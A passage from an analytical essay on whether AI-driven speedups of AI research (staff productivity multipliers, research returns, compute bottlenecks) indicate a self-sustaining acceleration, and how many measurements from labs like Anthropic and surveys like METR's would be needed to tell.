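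One of the rates he pools is far below the rest. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training produced all but a factor of about 2.6, which over 11 years is about 9% a year.

This result also undermines the slope of 6.5, which depends on the assumption that a better algorithm helps as much as a larger training run at any scale. The economists give an extreme counterexample, in which algorithmic improvements help only up to a limit set by the available compute. A lab with fixed compute would reach that limit and stop improving, however good its researchers were. But they add that labs may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were buying more compute every year. With fixed compute, labs would have a reason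 to look for other kinds.

### A steady past

Dividing the pace of progress by the growth rate of research effort gives *r* only while the pace is steady. On the day their new model arrives, all three imaginary laboratories have an *r* of 1 and a pace of 2 ln 3. Research effort is growing at ln 3 in the lab without feedback, 2 ln 3 in the lab with weak feedback and 3.5 ln 3 in the lab with strong feedback, so dividing the rates that day would give 2, 1 and 0.57. The ratio is too high where the pace is falling and too low where it is rising. The lab with strong feedback, the only one accelerating by itself, would therefore appear to have the poorest returns.

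Erdil and colleagues found an error of this kind in real data. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has records detailed enough to estimate *r* by fitting the whole law of research progress instead of dividing two averages. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while effort, measured by the number of tests its developers ran, grew by 23%. Dividing gives an *r* of 2.4, but the fitted value was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The fitted values imply that effort was growing far too slowly to sustain 55% growth in efficiency, so that growth rate should have been falling by roughly 17% a year. In the economists' calibration, Anthropic's fourfold gain would pass with an *r* of 2.4 but fall far short with an *r* of 0.83.

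A clean ratio also doesn't help if it uses the wrong measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, a narrow measure, such as the number of people working on the leading projects, often grows much faster than a broad one. The staff of a few AI companies is a narrow measure. If work elsewhere also contributed to their progress, effort grew more slowly than the calibration assumes, and *r* is higher.

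For AI labs, the assumption of steady growth has recently become hard to defend. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The economists mention this figure but set it aside because nobody outside the labs knows what part of research spending goes to inference. They also argue that because the tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, it should be paired with input growth from before this change. That is a fair way to estimate past *r*, but it means the verdict on 2026 relies on returns from an earlier period.

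A 100-fold rise in six months is a logarithmic growth rate of 9.2 per year, compared with 1.1 for staff and chips. If inference made up on average only 5% of research spending, the growth rate of effort would rise from 1.1 to at least 1.5. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled every year, the ratio would then be 0.73 or lower, even if the true returns hadn't changed and the benefits of the extra effort hadn't yet arrived.

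The same figure also casts doubt on constant elasticities. The paper also estimates how research effort responds to capability with a method that doesn't need a starting point. It multiplies inference's share of research spending by the extra inference compute that one more ECI point is worth, which older estimates put at 15 to 30%. If inference takes 10% of spending, one point adds 1.5 to 3% to research effort. Inference would have to take between 29 and 58% of spending to produce the 9% from Anthropic's survey. It would have to take just over half of spending to reach the 15% threshold with *r* at 1 at the higher estimate, and at the lower estimate even all of the spending would fall slightly short.

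OpenAI's share must have started at or below 1%, since it grew 100-fold. It could have gone from 0.01% to 1% of research compute, or from 0.5% to 50%. In the first case the feedback through inference is still tiny, and in the second it may be close to the threshold. Either way, if the paper's formula is right, the response of OpenAI's research to better models has grown enormously within half a year, so an average over the past two years is a poor estimate of its present size.

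## Does a very large speedup imply strong feedback by itself?

If each new model adds more to a lab's research than the one before, a very high multiplier might by itself be a sign of strong feedback. In a lab with a multiplier of 20, AI must already do most of the research. The little human work that remains holds the lab back, and the next model may remove much of it. This argument is correct under one assumption about how automation proceeds.

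### The case for yes

The following derivation is an illustration and comes from none of the papers. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the research at negligible cost, people do the rest, and every project needs both parts. As with the ten-hour coding job earlier, the lab goes twice as fast if AI does half of the work. In general:

*S* = 1 / (1 − *a*)

This gives a multiplier of 4 when AI does 75% of the research and 10 when it does 90%.

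Each extra percentage point in AI's share of the work speeds up the lab more when *S* is already high. Suppose a project would need 100 hours of human work without AI. When AI's share rises from 50% to 51%, the human part falls from 50 hours to 49 and the lab speeds up by 2%. When it rises from 90% to 91%, the human part falls from 10 hours to 9 and the lab speeds up by 11%. For small changes, one more percentage point raises *S* by about *S* percent.

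Suppose every ECI point automates the same number of percentage points. In the calibration from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, acceleration sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. If each point automates two more percentage points, effort rises by about 2 × *S* percent, which meets the threshold once *S* is above about 7.7. If each point automates four, *S* has to exceed only about 3.8.

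In both cases the lab is then 6.5 ECI points from full automation. At a multiplier of 7.7, people still do 13% of the work, and their share falls by two percentage points with each ECI point gained. At 3.8, they do 26%, and their share falls by four percentage points. Claude has recently gained at most about 14 ECI points a year, so gaining 6.5 would take about half a year or longer. On this assumption, a high multiplier implies strong feedback because the lab has little human work left to automate.

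The assumption even reverses the economists' verdict on Anthropic. They spread a fourfold gain evenly over 16 ECI points and got 9% per point. If AI's share of the work instead rose steadily from zero to 75% over the same 16 points, each point added 4.7 percentage points to that share. The latest point, which brought the multiplier to 4, would then have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. That result holds only if the fourfold figure is true of research effort, which the economists doubt. With Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55 multiplier, the latest point would have added only about 3%.

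### The shape of automation

AI's share of the work may not rise steadily. In this formula, the percentage gain in research speed depends only on the proportion of the *remaining* human work that an improvement removes, and this proportion could change in many ways.

The strength of feedback could stay constant as the speedup grows. If each ECI point removes a tenth of the work people still do, the human share falls from 50% to 45% at one stage and from 10% to 9% at another. The lab speeds up by the same factor both times, so feedback would be no stronger at a 50x speedup than at a 2x speedup.

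Automation could also approach a limit. Suppose AI can never do more than 90% of the research, and each ECI point closes about a fifth of the gap between AI's current share and that limit. Each point then frees less human time than the one before, and eventually very little. The table shows how fast research effort rises per ECI point at the moment of measurement in these three imaginary labs.

| How automation proceeds | *S* = 2 | *S* = 4 | *S* = 8 |
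|---|---|---|---|
| Each ECI point automates two more percentage points | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Each ECI point removes 10% of the remaining human work | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI's share approaches a ceiling of 90% | 16% | 12% | 4% |

With the threshold at 15.4%, the lab with steady automation is above it only at a multiplier of 8, and the lab with a ceiling only at 2. The lab in the middle row is never above it. Burtsev's threshold isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence either. In this example, a lab can even drop back below the threshold as its AI improves.

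A high multiplier does rule out some ceilings on how much research AI can automate. If the formula is right, a lab that truly reaches a multiplier of 8 must have automated at least 87.5% of its research, so the ceiling can't be 80%. But we can't infer from the multiplier whether the next obstacle is at 90% or 99%.

The system being improved can also limit the feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an AI system whose efficiency depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI helps to improve. Suppose the two use equal amounts of computing power. Making the AI-assisted one ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and even eliminating its computing use entirely cuts the total by only 50%. The lab could therefore report an enormous speedup on that part of its work while the whole system became at most twice as efficient. The paper predicts that AI will help most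 where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

### Two conditions at once

The formula for *S* also treats AI labour as free and unlimited. In Tadepalli's model, the lab has a fixed stock of chips, and the number of AI researchers it can run depends on how efficiently they use those chips. AI technology improves in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and in efficiency, which is the amount of work each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency, because he treats doing a task better and doing it with less computing power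 as interchangeable.

Research then cannot exceed either the combined labour of people and AI or a ceiling that depends on the tasks only people can do. If the lab needs its tasks in fixed proportions, this ceiling is 1/(1 − *a*) times what people would produce alone. The simple formula is therefore the special case of his model with fixed proportions and more AI labour than the lab can use.

Two hypothetical labs show why this matters. Each has 100 researchers, needs its tasks done in fixed proportions and has a multiplier of 4. In the first, AI can do 75% of the tasks and supplies the labour of 3,000 researchers. Most of that labour goes unused because people can't do the remaining tasks fast enough. Running AI more efficiently therefore adds nothing, while automating one more percentage point of the tasks makes research 4% faster. In the second lab, AI can do 95% of the tasks but supplies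 the labour of only 300 researchers, so people also do some of the tasks that AI could do. Automating more tasks adds nothing here, but running AI 10% more efficiently makes research 7.5% faster. The multiplier alone is not enough to tell which kind of progress would speed up either lab.

Tadepalli shows that acceleration with fixed staff and chips requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Efficiency alone fails because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, which economists call the Baumol effect. Capability alone fails because the same AI workforce has to spread itself over more and more tasks. Each condition compares a return with one:

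- The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour from the same chips doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.
- The capability return is the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

The smaller return determines whether progress eventually accelerates. Neither condition includes the present multiplier or the share of tasks that AI can do today.

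To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than a cutoff and no longer ones, and he fits the distribution of long tasks to 96 tasks from METR's test suite. With this distribution, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, whatever the starting level. He therefore *assumes* the constant proportion in the middle row of the table and uses the data only to estimate its size.

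METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He also assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another, so each automated task raises the ceiling more than in the simple formula. He estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At this return, doubling cumulative research raises the human ceiling about elevenfold, though actual research rises that much only if there is enough AI labour to reach the ceiling. The estimate depends a good deal on substitution, since the other baseline values would give a return of about 1.35 if the lab needed its tasks in fixed proportions.

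The efficiency return is the 1.07 estimate quoted earlier, which is far closer to the line. Tadepalli's baseline has AI efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. His main source for efficiency is the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That source alone is consistent with anything from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold progress a year. It also covers only April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff growth figure goes back to late 2022.

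Both conditions held in the 49% of simulated draws that ended in an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The efficiency return was smaller than the capability return in 80% of draws, so the outcome depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. The growth of research staff is the next largest source of uncertainty, at 11%. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost no uncertainty, because the capability condition usually holds anyway.

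These results weaken the case for inferring feedback from a high multiplier. The multiplier seems to track automation better than it tracks other parts of AI progress, but automation probably doesn't determine the outcome in this model. However, the model leaves out computing power for experiments. It also treats research judgement better than any human's only as an efficiency gain, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. Because the model assumes that some tasks always remain for people, it doesn't cover a lab with no human work left.

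### Full automation

Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, start from that case, where AI does everything. 1/(1 − *a*) is then infinite, but the lab's speed is finite because its chips can run only so many AI researchers. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many, so better software directly multiplies the workforce. Eth and Davidson therefore set θ to one and ask only whether *r* exceeds one.

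In their toy model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates and the formula diverges after eight months. Both versions start with one researcher working at the same speed, but *r* is about 0.63 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

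Full automation is also the clearest case in which a huge speedup need not lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such a workforce could make progress many times faster, but progress could still slow from then on. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when full automation arrives, down from about six months at the time of the report. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. By the same arithmetic, the doubling time returns to six months after about 14 months, by which time the software has improved about 64-fold.

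In the steady-automation lab from the beginning of this section, feedback grows without limit as the human part approaches zero only if AI labour is unlimited. With a fixed number of chips and the economists' *r* of 1, the lab would pass the threshold shortly before full automation. Once there was no human work left to remove, feedback would fall back to exactly the threshold, and progress would continue at a constant pace. A strong feedback reading taken during the last months of automation could therefore reflect a temporary spurt.

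The assumption that θ is one is also open to some doubt. It is close to simple counting for the efficiency of *running* AI, since halving the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number a lab can run. More efficient *training* gives the lab a more capable AI instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to assume that this raises the effective workforce in proportion. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. They point out that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would be worth more than the model allows.

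### Computing power for experiments

A lab with millions of AI researchers would still have to run experiments to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's objection that, if experiments and insight complement each other, an acceleration from software can last only until computing power runs short. How far the acceleration gets depends on how strongly they complement each other, and Epoch knew of no good estimate of that.

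Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above one, the two inputs are substitutes, so a lab with enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing its experiments more carefully. If it is below one, they are complements, and a shortage of chips eventually limits what any number of researchers can do.

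In the main specification, the elasticity is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the labs shifted their spending towards it, as they would if compute and researchers were good substitutes. The other specification counts experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages as models grew, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

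These numbers lead to very different conditions for an explosion under full automation with a fixed stock of chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | *r* must exceed one |
| Exactly one | *r* times labour's exponent in research effort must exceed one |
| Below one | Ideas must get easier to find as AI improves |

The top row is Forethought's condition. The condition in the middle row would require an *r* above about 1.8 if we use Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the bottom row fairly implausible, because it would let even a fixed staff of humans produce an explosion without AI.

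It's hard to choose between the two estimates. Both rest on the same 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. This is especially a problem for the estimate based on large experiments, because a constant ratio means that the number of such experiments a lab can run never changes. The raw-compute estimate has somewhat better data, but controlling for the size of training runs changed its result completely, which should not have happened if it were correctly specified.

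How tightly the limit in the second specification binds depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. More efficient algorithms alone do not relax that limit, because they raise the effective computing power for research and for training equally. But if AI researchers learned to extrapolate better from small experiments, the same chips would yield more useful results. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and they consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

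If compute is a bottleneck, a large speedup in staff's own work can coexist with very weak feedback. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, the two matter equally at the start, and the number of chips stays fixed. Four times the labour then produces 1.6 times the research effort, and another 1% of labour adds 0.2% to that effort. Twenty times the labour produces 1.9 times the effort, and another 1% adds only 0.05%. Under these assumptions, research effort can never reach twice its original level. A credible multiplier well above two for the lab's whole research output would therefore rule this case out. Anthropic's survey can't rule it out, because it asked about the productivity of staff.

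### Evidence for a forecast

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, treats a high multiplier as important but does not claim that it proves a feedback loop. If he came to believe that Anthropic's staff were getting the equivalent of working four times as fast, he would tentatively shorten his median forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's coding, from four years to about 1.3. He would also shorten his median for AI that matches humans at AI research from five years to about 2.5.

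He explains in a footnote that almost all of this change would come from believing that AI is further along than he had thought, and little from faster progress from the same starting point. He estimates that a true fourfold gain would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. It matters more that an AI able to help that much probably has few abilities left to acquire before it can do the whole job. He can infer this without knowing θ, or even whether the extra research leads to better models.

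As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks full automation is equally likely to be near or far. She expects to see a true fourfold gain by now with a probability of 60% if it is near and 10% if it is far. After seeing the gain, she should put the probability that automation is near at about 86%. Now suppose she is also unsure whether feedback is above or below the threshold, and a fourfold gain is equally likely either way. Seeing the gain should then leave her just as unsure about feedback. If the gain were somewhat more likely with strong feedback, she should raise her probability of strong feedback a little, but the gain still wouldn't establish that feedback is strong.

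The argument depends on the gain being real, and Greenblatt believes that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question estimate it is closer to 1.5x than 4x. He also thinks the size of the gain is an unusually useful point of disagreement for forecasters, because better measurement could change minds on both sides. He would shorten his timelines if the gain turned out to be much higher than he expects, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it turned out to be much lower.

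A very large speedup would matter even without feedback. Take the imaginary no-feedback lab from earlier, and let a new model raise its research effort tenfold instead of twofold. Its efficiency then rises 21-fold over the next year instead of tripling, equivalent to almost 2.8 years of progress at the old rate. The pace then falls back towards its old level, and the lab stays about 2.1 years ahead of schedule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that sudden gains in capability leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. That warning would apply just as much to the no-feedback lab during that first year.

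## When are two measurements needed, and are two enough?

Measuring feedback strength means comparing the change in research effort with the change in capability, and a single speedup figure contains neither. The table lists the minimum data needed for each kind of claim, assuming every measurement is exact.

| Claim | Least data |
|---|---|
| AI makes research *S* times as fast today | One multiplier |
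| AI is improving at a certain pace | Capability at two dates |
| The pace has changed | Capability at three dates |
| AI helps research more than it used to | Multipliers at two dates |
| Feedback has a certain strength | Multipliers at two dates, and the capability gained between them |
| Feedback is getting stronger | Multipliers and capability at three dates |
| The acceleration can sustain itself | Feedback strength, and the returns to research |

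Measurement errors grow when we compare one difference with another. Suppose a lab measures its ECI at three dates half a year apart, and each score has a standard error of one point. If the middle score is one point too high, progress appears two points a year too fast in the first half-year and two points a year too slow in the second. With errors in all three scores, the estimated change in pace has a standard error of about five points a year. Claude has recently gained about 14 points a year, so three dates are enough to detect only a large change in pace.

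Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, a steady gain in ECI points counts as a steady pace only because we treat the ECI as the logarithm of capability.

### The multiplier in the middle

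With two multipliers, *S*₁ and *S*₂, the average gain per ECI point is ln(*S*₂/*S*₁) divided by the number of points gained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* had only one multiplier, Anthropic's fourfold figure, so it assumed a starting multiplier of one and calculated an average gain of about 9% per point over 16 points.

Now suppose Anthropic's staff had also answered the question six ECI points ago, and had said 1.5. Today's figure is still 4, but the gain over the last six points is about 16% a point, slightly above the threshold of roughly 15%. Other answers would have led to different conclusions:

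| Multiplier six points ago | Gain per point over the first ten points | Gain per point over the last six |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4% | 16% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | 11% | 5% |

All three rows start at 1 and end at 4, but feedback gets stronger in the first two and weaker in the third. The last stretch passes the threshold only if the missing answer is below about 1.6. Two multipliers are therefore enough to calculate an average, but that average is informative about the present only if both are recent.

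### Three pairs of figures

Anthropic has recently published something close to a pair of measurements. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports productivity gains of between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If a 100% gain means twice the productivity, the mean is a multiplier of about 2.5. Two months later, the multiplier for Mythos Preview was about 4.

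Taken at face value, these figures put feedback above the threshold if Mythos is less than 3.0 ECI points ahead of Opus 4.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares other Claude models on the ECI, but not these two. At Claude's average pace, two months would bring about 2.3 points, which implies a gain of 20% per point. But on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress sped up around Mythos by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3. Applying those factors to the average pace gives a gap of between 4 and 10 points and a gain of between 5% and 11% per point. That is only a rough guess, because the slopes from Anthropic's version cover several models.

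The two surveys are also hard to compare. The Opus 4.6 survey had 16 respondents, while the Mythos survey was, according to METR, a Slack poll of 130 people. With only 16 answers, a single one can change the mean a lot. Without the person who reported a 700% gain, the mean multiplier for Opus 4.6 falls from 2.5 to below 2.2.

Anthropic also used an ordinary average for Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean for Mythos. The published range, mean and median imply that the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was at most about 2.3. Using that figure instead of the ordinary average raises the break-even gap from 3.0 points to at least 3.6. The survey questions may also have differed. In the Mythos survey, Anthropic asked for a comparison with no AI at all, but a gain "from the use of Claude Opus 4.6" could also mean a gain over earlier models.

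Finally, both figures measure staff productivity. If research effort rises only with the 0.55 power of labour, as in Greenblatt's formula, the break-even gap is about 1.7 points with the published means and at least 2.0 with geometric means. Anthropic is then more likely to have been below the threshold, but the two figures are too poor to establish whether it was.

Greenblatt, using the same definition for both models, guesses that the speedup is about 1.3 for Opus 4.5 and 1.55 for Mythos. Even if research effort rose as much as labour, these guesses would meet the threshold only if the two models were little more than one ECI point apart.

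Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another pair of estimates in February 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models provided "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", and that six months earlier it had been maybe 5%. The multiplier therefore rose from 1.05 to between 1.15 and 1.20, an increase of 10 to 14%, although the extra speed tripled or quadrupled. At 14 ECI points a year, that increase is between 1 and 2% per point. If he meant the speed of overall AI progress, and we use Greenblatt's assumption that only two thirds of that progress comes from algorithms, the gain in research effort is still below 3% per point.

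His figures may be compatible with the much higher multiplier of 2.5 that his staff reported in the same month. Going from 2.5 for staff productivity to 1.15 or 1.20 overall implies an elasticity of between 0.15 and 0.20, in line with the 0.19 implied by Anthropic's estimate in the Mythos system card.

Amodei gave both numbers on the same occasion, so the earlier one is a recollection. He also described a snowball gathering momentum, "10%, 20%, 25%, 40%", but didn't say which dates or models these steps correspond to, so we can't calculate a rate from them.

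METR's survey of 349 technical workers has the same limitation. It covers three dates, but METR ran it only once, between February and April 2026. The median respondent recalled a multiplier of 1.3 for the value of their work in March 2025, estimated 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. At 14 ECI points a year, the first rise is about 3% a point and the second less than 2%. The respondents evidently expect AI to keep helping more, but by a smaller proportion each year. Probably few of them worked this out, and people can easily make recalled and forecast figures fit a smooth trend. METR also treated a falling estimate as a possible sign of a bad response, although it removed only 10 respondents in total.

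METR wants to repeat the survey with the same people. It could then compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report that year.

### What has to stay the same

A second survey is useful only if the difference between the answers comes from AI. If staff always overstate their multiplier by a factor of 1.5, the factor cancels when we divide one answer by the other. But errors that change between the two dates distort the comparison.

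Changing the definition between measurements is the easiest way to produce a false change in the multiplier. METR asked about the value of AI in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. It had expected two of these questions to get about the same answer, but the answers differed meaningfully. If a lab used the wording with the lowest median first and the one with the highest median half a year later, its multiplier would appear to rise by 43%. Over the seven ECI points that Claude gains in half a year, that would look like feedback of 5% per point.

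People's tasks change between measurements even when the question stays the same. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff overstate their gain from AI by counting low-value tasks they do only because AI has made them easy. Better AI adds more of these tasks, so the overstatement probably grows and makes feedback look stronger than it is.

A lab could avoid this by asking about a fixed list of research jobs, much as Burtsev defines capability by a fixed set of tasks. But the list would gradually go out of date and would miss valuable work that became possible only with AI.

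The people being measured also change. Staff at the leading labs has grown two- to threefold a year, so after a year at least half of them are new. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, and METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. A different mix of respondents can therefore be mistaken for a change in the technology. Asking the same people again solves this, but by then they will have had more practice with AI, which can raise the multiplier without a better model.

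Keeping the no-AI baseline fixed may be the hardest part. METR (2026) reported that some software developers in its trials were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and that one finished none of these tasks. The tasks people complete without AI are then no longer a fair sample of the tasks they would do with it. Some developers also struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR considers the trial's central estimate a bad proxy for AI's real effect on productivity.

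The multiplier also depends on what "without AI" means. A lab that has organised its work around AI would probably lose more speed by switching it off tomorrow than it gained by introducing it. Its multiplier could rise just because its researchers had got out of the habit of working without AI.

### Growth from outside the loop

Suppose a lab's algorithms triple in efficiency each year, and this pace is itself rising at 20% a year. Whether the acceleration could sustain itself depends on what the lab has been buying. If we set λ and β to one in the law of research progress, we can solve for *r*θ, which has to exceed one:

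- If people and chips have stayed fixed, *r*θ is about 1.17.
- If they have doubled each year, *r*θ is about 0.54.
- If they have tripled each year, *r*θ is about 0.17.

So even a perfectly measured change in the pace of progress is compatible with strong feedback or almost none. We also need to know how fast research effort from outside the feedback loop has grown.

Multipliers have a similar problem, because a lab can raise its multiplier by running more AI as well as by running better AI. Suppose a lab spends an average of 10% of its research budget on running models, and better models add 3% to its research effort per ECI point, as in the earlier calculation. If the lab also increases the amount of AI it runs tenfold while it gains six points, the increase adds nearly 4% per point. A calculation from two measurements would then give almost 7% per point, and less than half of that is feedback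 from capability. The error could be large in practice, since OpenAI reports a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute it uses for internal coding.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests measuring growth in total effort as growth in research spending minus the rise in input prices. Labs would have to build their own price index, since the price of computing power is falling rapidly and wages are not.

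Some of the outside growth may also be an effect of AI. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which help to make better models. The paper treats this as a separate economic feedback loop that already operates in individual companies. A lab could therefore keep accelerating with *r*θ below one, as long as its customers paid for enough chips. This acceleration would not count as self-sustaining, but outsiders could find it hard to distinguish from acceleration that does.

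### How far apart?

A new model can help researchers as soon as they start using it. It affects the pace of AI progress only later, after they have tried out ideas with it, tested them at scale and built the ones that work into the next model. Ord calls the time one pass through this loop takes the *generation time*. His examples range from seconds for improving the software scaffold around a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for replacing the machines that print today's chips.

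If a lab measures its multiplier twice within one model generation, it is mostly measuring how well people have learned to use the same model. To measure the whole loop, it has to wait until research results from the time of the first measurement have gone into a successor model. For changes in pretraining, this probably takes at least several months. Burtsev assumes half a year in his main scenarios, which he calls plausible but doesn't estimate from data. Ord suggests requiring the leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and later reinforcement learning.

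Even a whole generation may be far too short to see feedback in the pace of progress. Burtsev derives an approximate formula for how fast a small head start grows when a lab is near the threshold:

growth rate ≈ *vσ* × (*N* − 1) / (1 + *vσ* × *N* × τ)

Here *N* is his reproduction number, *v* is the lab's speed, and τ (tau) is the delay. σ is the hardening of the research frontier, so *vσ* is the rate at which research gets harder over time.

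For a lab whose efficiency triples every year, with a β of one, *vσ* is about 1.1 per year. If the lab has a reproduction number of 1.1 and a delay of half a year, a 1% lead grows to about 1.07% in a year and takes ten years to double. If the reproduction number is 0.9 instead, the same lead shrinks to 0.93% in a year. The two cases are on opposite sides of the threshold, but nobody could tell them apart within a year by watching the lab's capability.

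With outside inputs fixed, the pace rises at the same rate as the head start. In the lab above the threshold, a pace of 14 ECI points a year would become 15 a year later. With the errors assumed earlier, this change would be too small to detect from three scores taken half a year apart. Even with scores a year apart, the estimated change in pace would have a standard error of more than two points a year.

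Patel asked Amodei why, if coding models help so much, the company with the best one doesn't keep a lasting lead, when the top labs swap places every few months. Amodei replied that the advantage had been too small to matter until recently and was gradually growing. Burtsev's formula somewhat supports this answer, because a lab slightly above the threshold would need years to pull away. The lack of a lasting lead is better evidence against strong feedback than against weak feedback, although even strong feedback takes time to produce a lead. In Burtsev's model, a head start can't grow by more than a factor of *N* per delay in the long run, however much research speeds up. With an *N* of 1.25 and a delay of half a year, the limit is 56% a year.

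Burtsev concludes that telling the two regimes apart requires estimates of feedback and of the growing difficulty of research over several development cycles. Multipliers are more useful for this than capability scores alone, but their errors also limit how close together the measurements can be. If each multiplier has an error of about 25%, two measurements taken three ECI points apart give an error of about 10 percentage points in the gain per point, which is too large to be useful. Over seven points, or half a year at Claude's pace, the error falls to about 4.5 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish feedback of 4% a point from the 15% threshold, but not 12% from 15%. Over 16 points the error is 2 percentage points, but the result may then describe a period that ended long ago.

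So a sensible plan would be to measure after every major model generation, roughly twice a year if half a year is the right delay, and keep every result. Two surveys half a year apart could rule out very weak or very strong feedback. A lab would need a third survey to detect a change in feedback, and the difference between the two slopes would have an error of about eight percentage points.

Generation time also affects how to interpret a faster pace. A lab can double its pace of progress by getting twice the gain from each generation or by finishing each one in half the time. Ord expects acceleration from shorter generations to end when they can't get any shorter. If each generation still improved AI by a fixed proportion, progress would then continue exponentially at the new pace until it approached some other limit.

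More measurements would not remove every doubt. Ord shows that data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards a vertical asymptote without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. This is because faster growth in one part of the path can make up for slow growth in another. A feedback elasticity above one would still be some evidence for an explosion. He also recommends looking at how the elasticity has been changing and how much shorter generations could get. His argument is about a literal singularity, so a lab can still measure whether its progress is sustaining an acceleration now.

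### Assuming the rate

Forecasters can't wait several years for a good series of measurements, so they often assume the missing growth rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, assumes that coding uplift *minus one* doubles every five months. An uplift of one means AI gives no help, so subtracting one leaves the extra speed. An uplift of 1.5 today would then become 2 after five months, 3 after ten, 5 after fifteen and 9 after twenty.

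The pairs above imply very different doubling times for the extra speed:

| Pair | Multiplier minus one | Time between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff surveys | 1.52 → 3 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Amodei, speaking to Patel | 0.05 → 0.15–0.20 | 6 months | 3–4 months |
| Greenblatt's guesses | 0.3 → 0.55 | 4½ months | 5 months |
| METR's respondents, looking back | 0.3 → 1 | 12 months | 7 months |
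| METR's respondents, looking ahead | 1 → 1.5 | 12 months | 21 months |

Five months is well within this range, but the range is wide and the rows measure different things, none of them coding alone. With a doubling time of 21 months, a multiplier of 1.5 would grow to only about 2 after 20 months, compared with 9 under Kokotajlo's assumption.

The form of the assumption matters as well as the number. Doubling the extra speed hardly changes the uplift while the uplift is close to one, but almost doubles it once the uplift is large. If capability keeps rising by 14 ECI points a year, Kokotajlo's rule implies that uplift grows by 4% per point when it is 1.5 and by 8% per point when it is 3, approaching 12% as uplift increases. A model with this rule will therefore always show coding uplift becoming more sensitive to capability, whatever uplift the forecaster enters for today.

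## Can an experiment at one date replace a time series?

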